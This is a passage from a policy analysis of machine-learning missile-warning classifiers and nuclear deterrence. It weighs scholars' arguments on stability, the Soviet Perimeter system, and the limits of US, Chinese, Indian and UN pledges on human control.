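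Faster classification can't give India and Pakistan much more time to decide, because most of a missile's flight would be over before two kinds of sensor had confirmed it. They can reduce the danger more by making sure that enough of their weapons would survive an attack, so that neither has to decide within seven minutes. A highly accurate warning system could do harm if a government trusted it enough to act without confirmation from the second sensor.

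### Who expects a gain

Cox and Williams argued in 2021 that artificial intelligence could make nuclear deterrence more stable. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) cites them among those who expect it to have stabilising effects, for example by providing more accurate and timely warning that gives leaders time to consider a response. The argument is strongest for false alarms that staff resolve slowly, such as those of June 1980, when automatically checking the warnings against sensor data could have ended the alarms within seconds.

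However, NORAD obtained most of that gain in the early 1980s without machine learning, and most of the remaining delay is the wait for a second sensor. More accurate warning also provides more time only if governments choose to use it to wait, and the record of the superpowers and China gives little reason to assume that they will.

Horowitz and colleagues expect many uses of automation to make nuclear operations more reliable and give leaders more time, provided that states use it properly. They point to airliners and nuclear power plants, where automation has improved safety. They argue that how well it works for nuclear weapons will depend on design, training and organisational culture as much as on the technology.

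This is the most convincing of the positions, but the analysis by Horowitz and his co-authors also gives a reason to doubt it. They expect states that doubt their ability to retaliate to be the most willing to accept risky automation, including in early warning. Those states would be under the most pressure to respond quickly and have the least patience for slow testing, so the conditions for a gain are least likely to hold where the danger is greatest. They also thought in 2019 that cautious bureaucracies were unlikely to lead in using machine learning for nuclear operations. That now looks too reassuring, given the classifier the Space Force has funded and the machine learning in FORGE.

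Podvig argues that the design of the command network matters more than the technology, which supports sceptics who expect little gain. Others expect harm. Schwartz and Horowitz cite work by Chyba, Johnson and Futter for the concern that automated systems decide so quickly that a conflict could escalate before people could step in. This concern applies mainly to machines that act. A classifier that labels a track for an operator doesn't launch anything, and removing it would not give the operator more time.

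Reliable warning could also make it easier to automate the decision to launch. In experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz, British members of parliament and two samples of the public considered a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia threatened countries that came to Estonia's aid. Responses from all three groups gave at least some evidence that an automated launch system made a nuclear threat more credible or effective, though the results were somewhat inconsistent. Leaders might therefore want such a system for bargaining, despite the danger, and accurate sensors would remove one objection to it.

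The main historical example, the Soviet Union's semi-automatic Perimeter system, is less alarming on this point. Once switched on, it looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and checked whether it could still reach the leadership. If it couldn't, it passed launch authority to officers in a bunker. A false satellite report of missiles in flight could not have met these conditions. Because Perimeter was meant to ensure retaliation even if the leaders died, it may also have made it easier for them to wait before ordering a launch.

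### Promises of human control

By late 2026 several governments had promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. Most of these promises concern the decision to launch and do not limit how much software may shape the information used to make it.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In October 2026, India told a UN disarmament debate that humans should make this decision, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Neither statement covers warning software, so a president who launched because a classifier had wrongly reported an attack would have complied with both.

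American law is slightly broader. In December 2024 Congress declared it US policy that artificial intelligence should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checks on messages from command authorities and the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires human action. These safeguards mostly protect orders sent to the forces rather than warnings sent to the president, such as false alarms.

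The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decisions on nuclear use, and France and Britain have used similar wording. Judging whether a missile warning is real is surely critical to informing such a decision, so this wording probably covers the operators at a warning centre. However, it is a statement of policy, which a later administration can change.

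The broadest international text is resolution 80/23, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It calls for human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use artificial intelligence. It doesn't mention early warning. A government could read it as covering warning software, since many American documents count warning sensors as part of nuclear command and control, and the resolution's preamble refers to misleading outputs and shorter response times. But the text could just as easily be read as covering only the systems that carry orders.

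The resolution isn't legally binding. The United Nations recorded 118 votes in favour, nine against and 44 abstentions. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) points out that all the nuclear-weapon states, the countries the resolution matters to most, either opposed it or abstained. The opponents included the United States, Russia, France, Britain, Israel and North Korea. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that a companion resolution on military artificial intelligence in general passed its committee vote by 166 to five. That wider support suggests that much of the resistance is specific to nuclear command.

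The General Assembly put the subject on the agenda of its next session, which opened in September 2026. It also called for common understandings in other forums, including meetings of treaty members. One such meeting, the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026).

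Even a rule that clearly covered warning software would need to specify more than "human control". None of these texts limits a classifier's error rate, requires independent tests or recommends that commanders receive each sensor's report separately. The UN General Assembly does urge nuclear-weapon states to put human oversight into practice and to report voluntarily on how they do so. Those reports could include how often operators catch the software's mistakes, without revealing how the sensors work.
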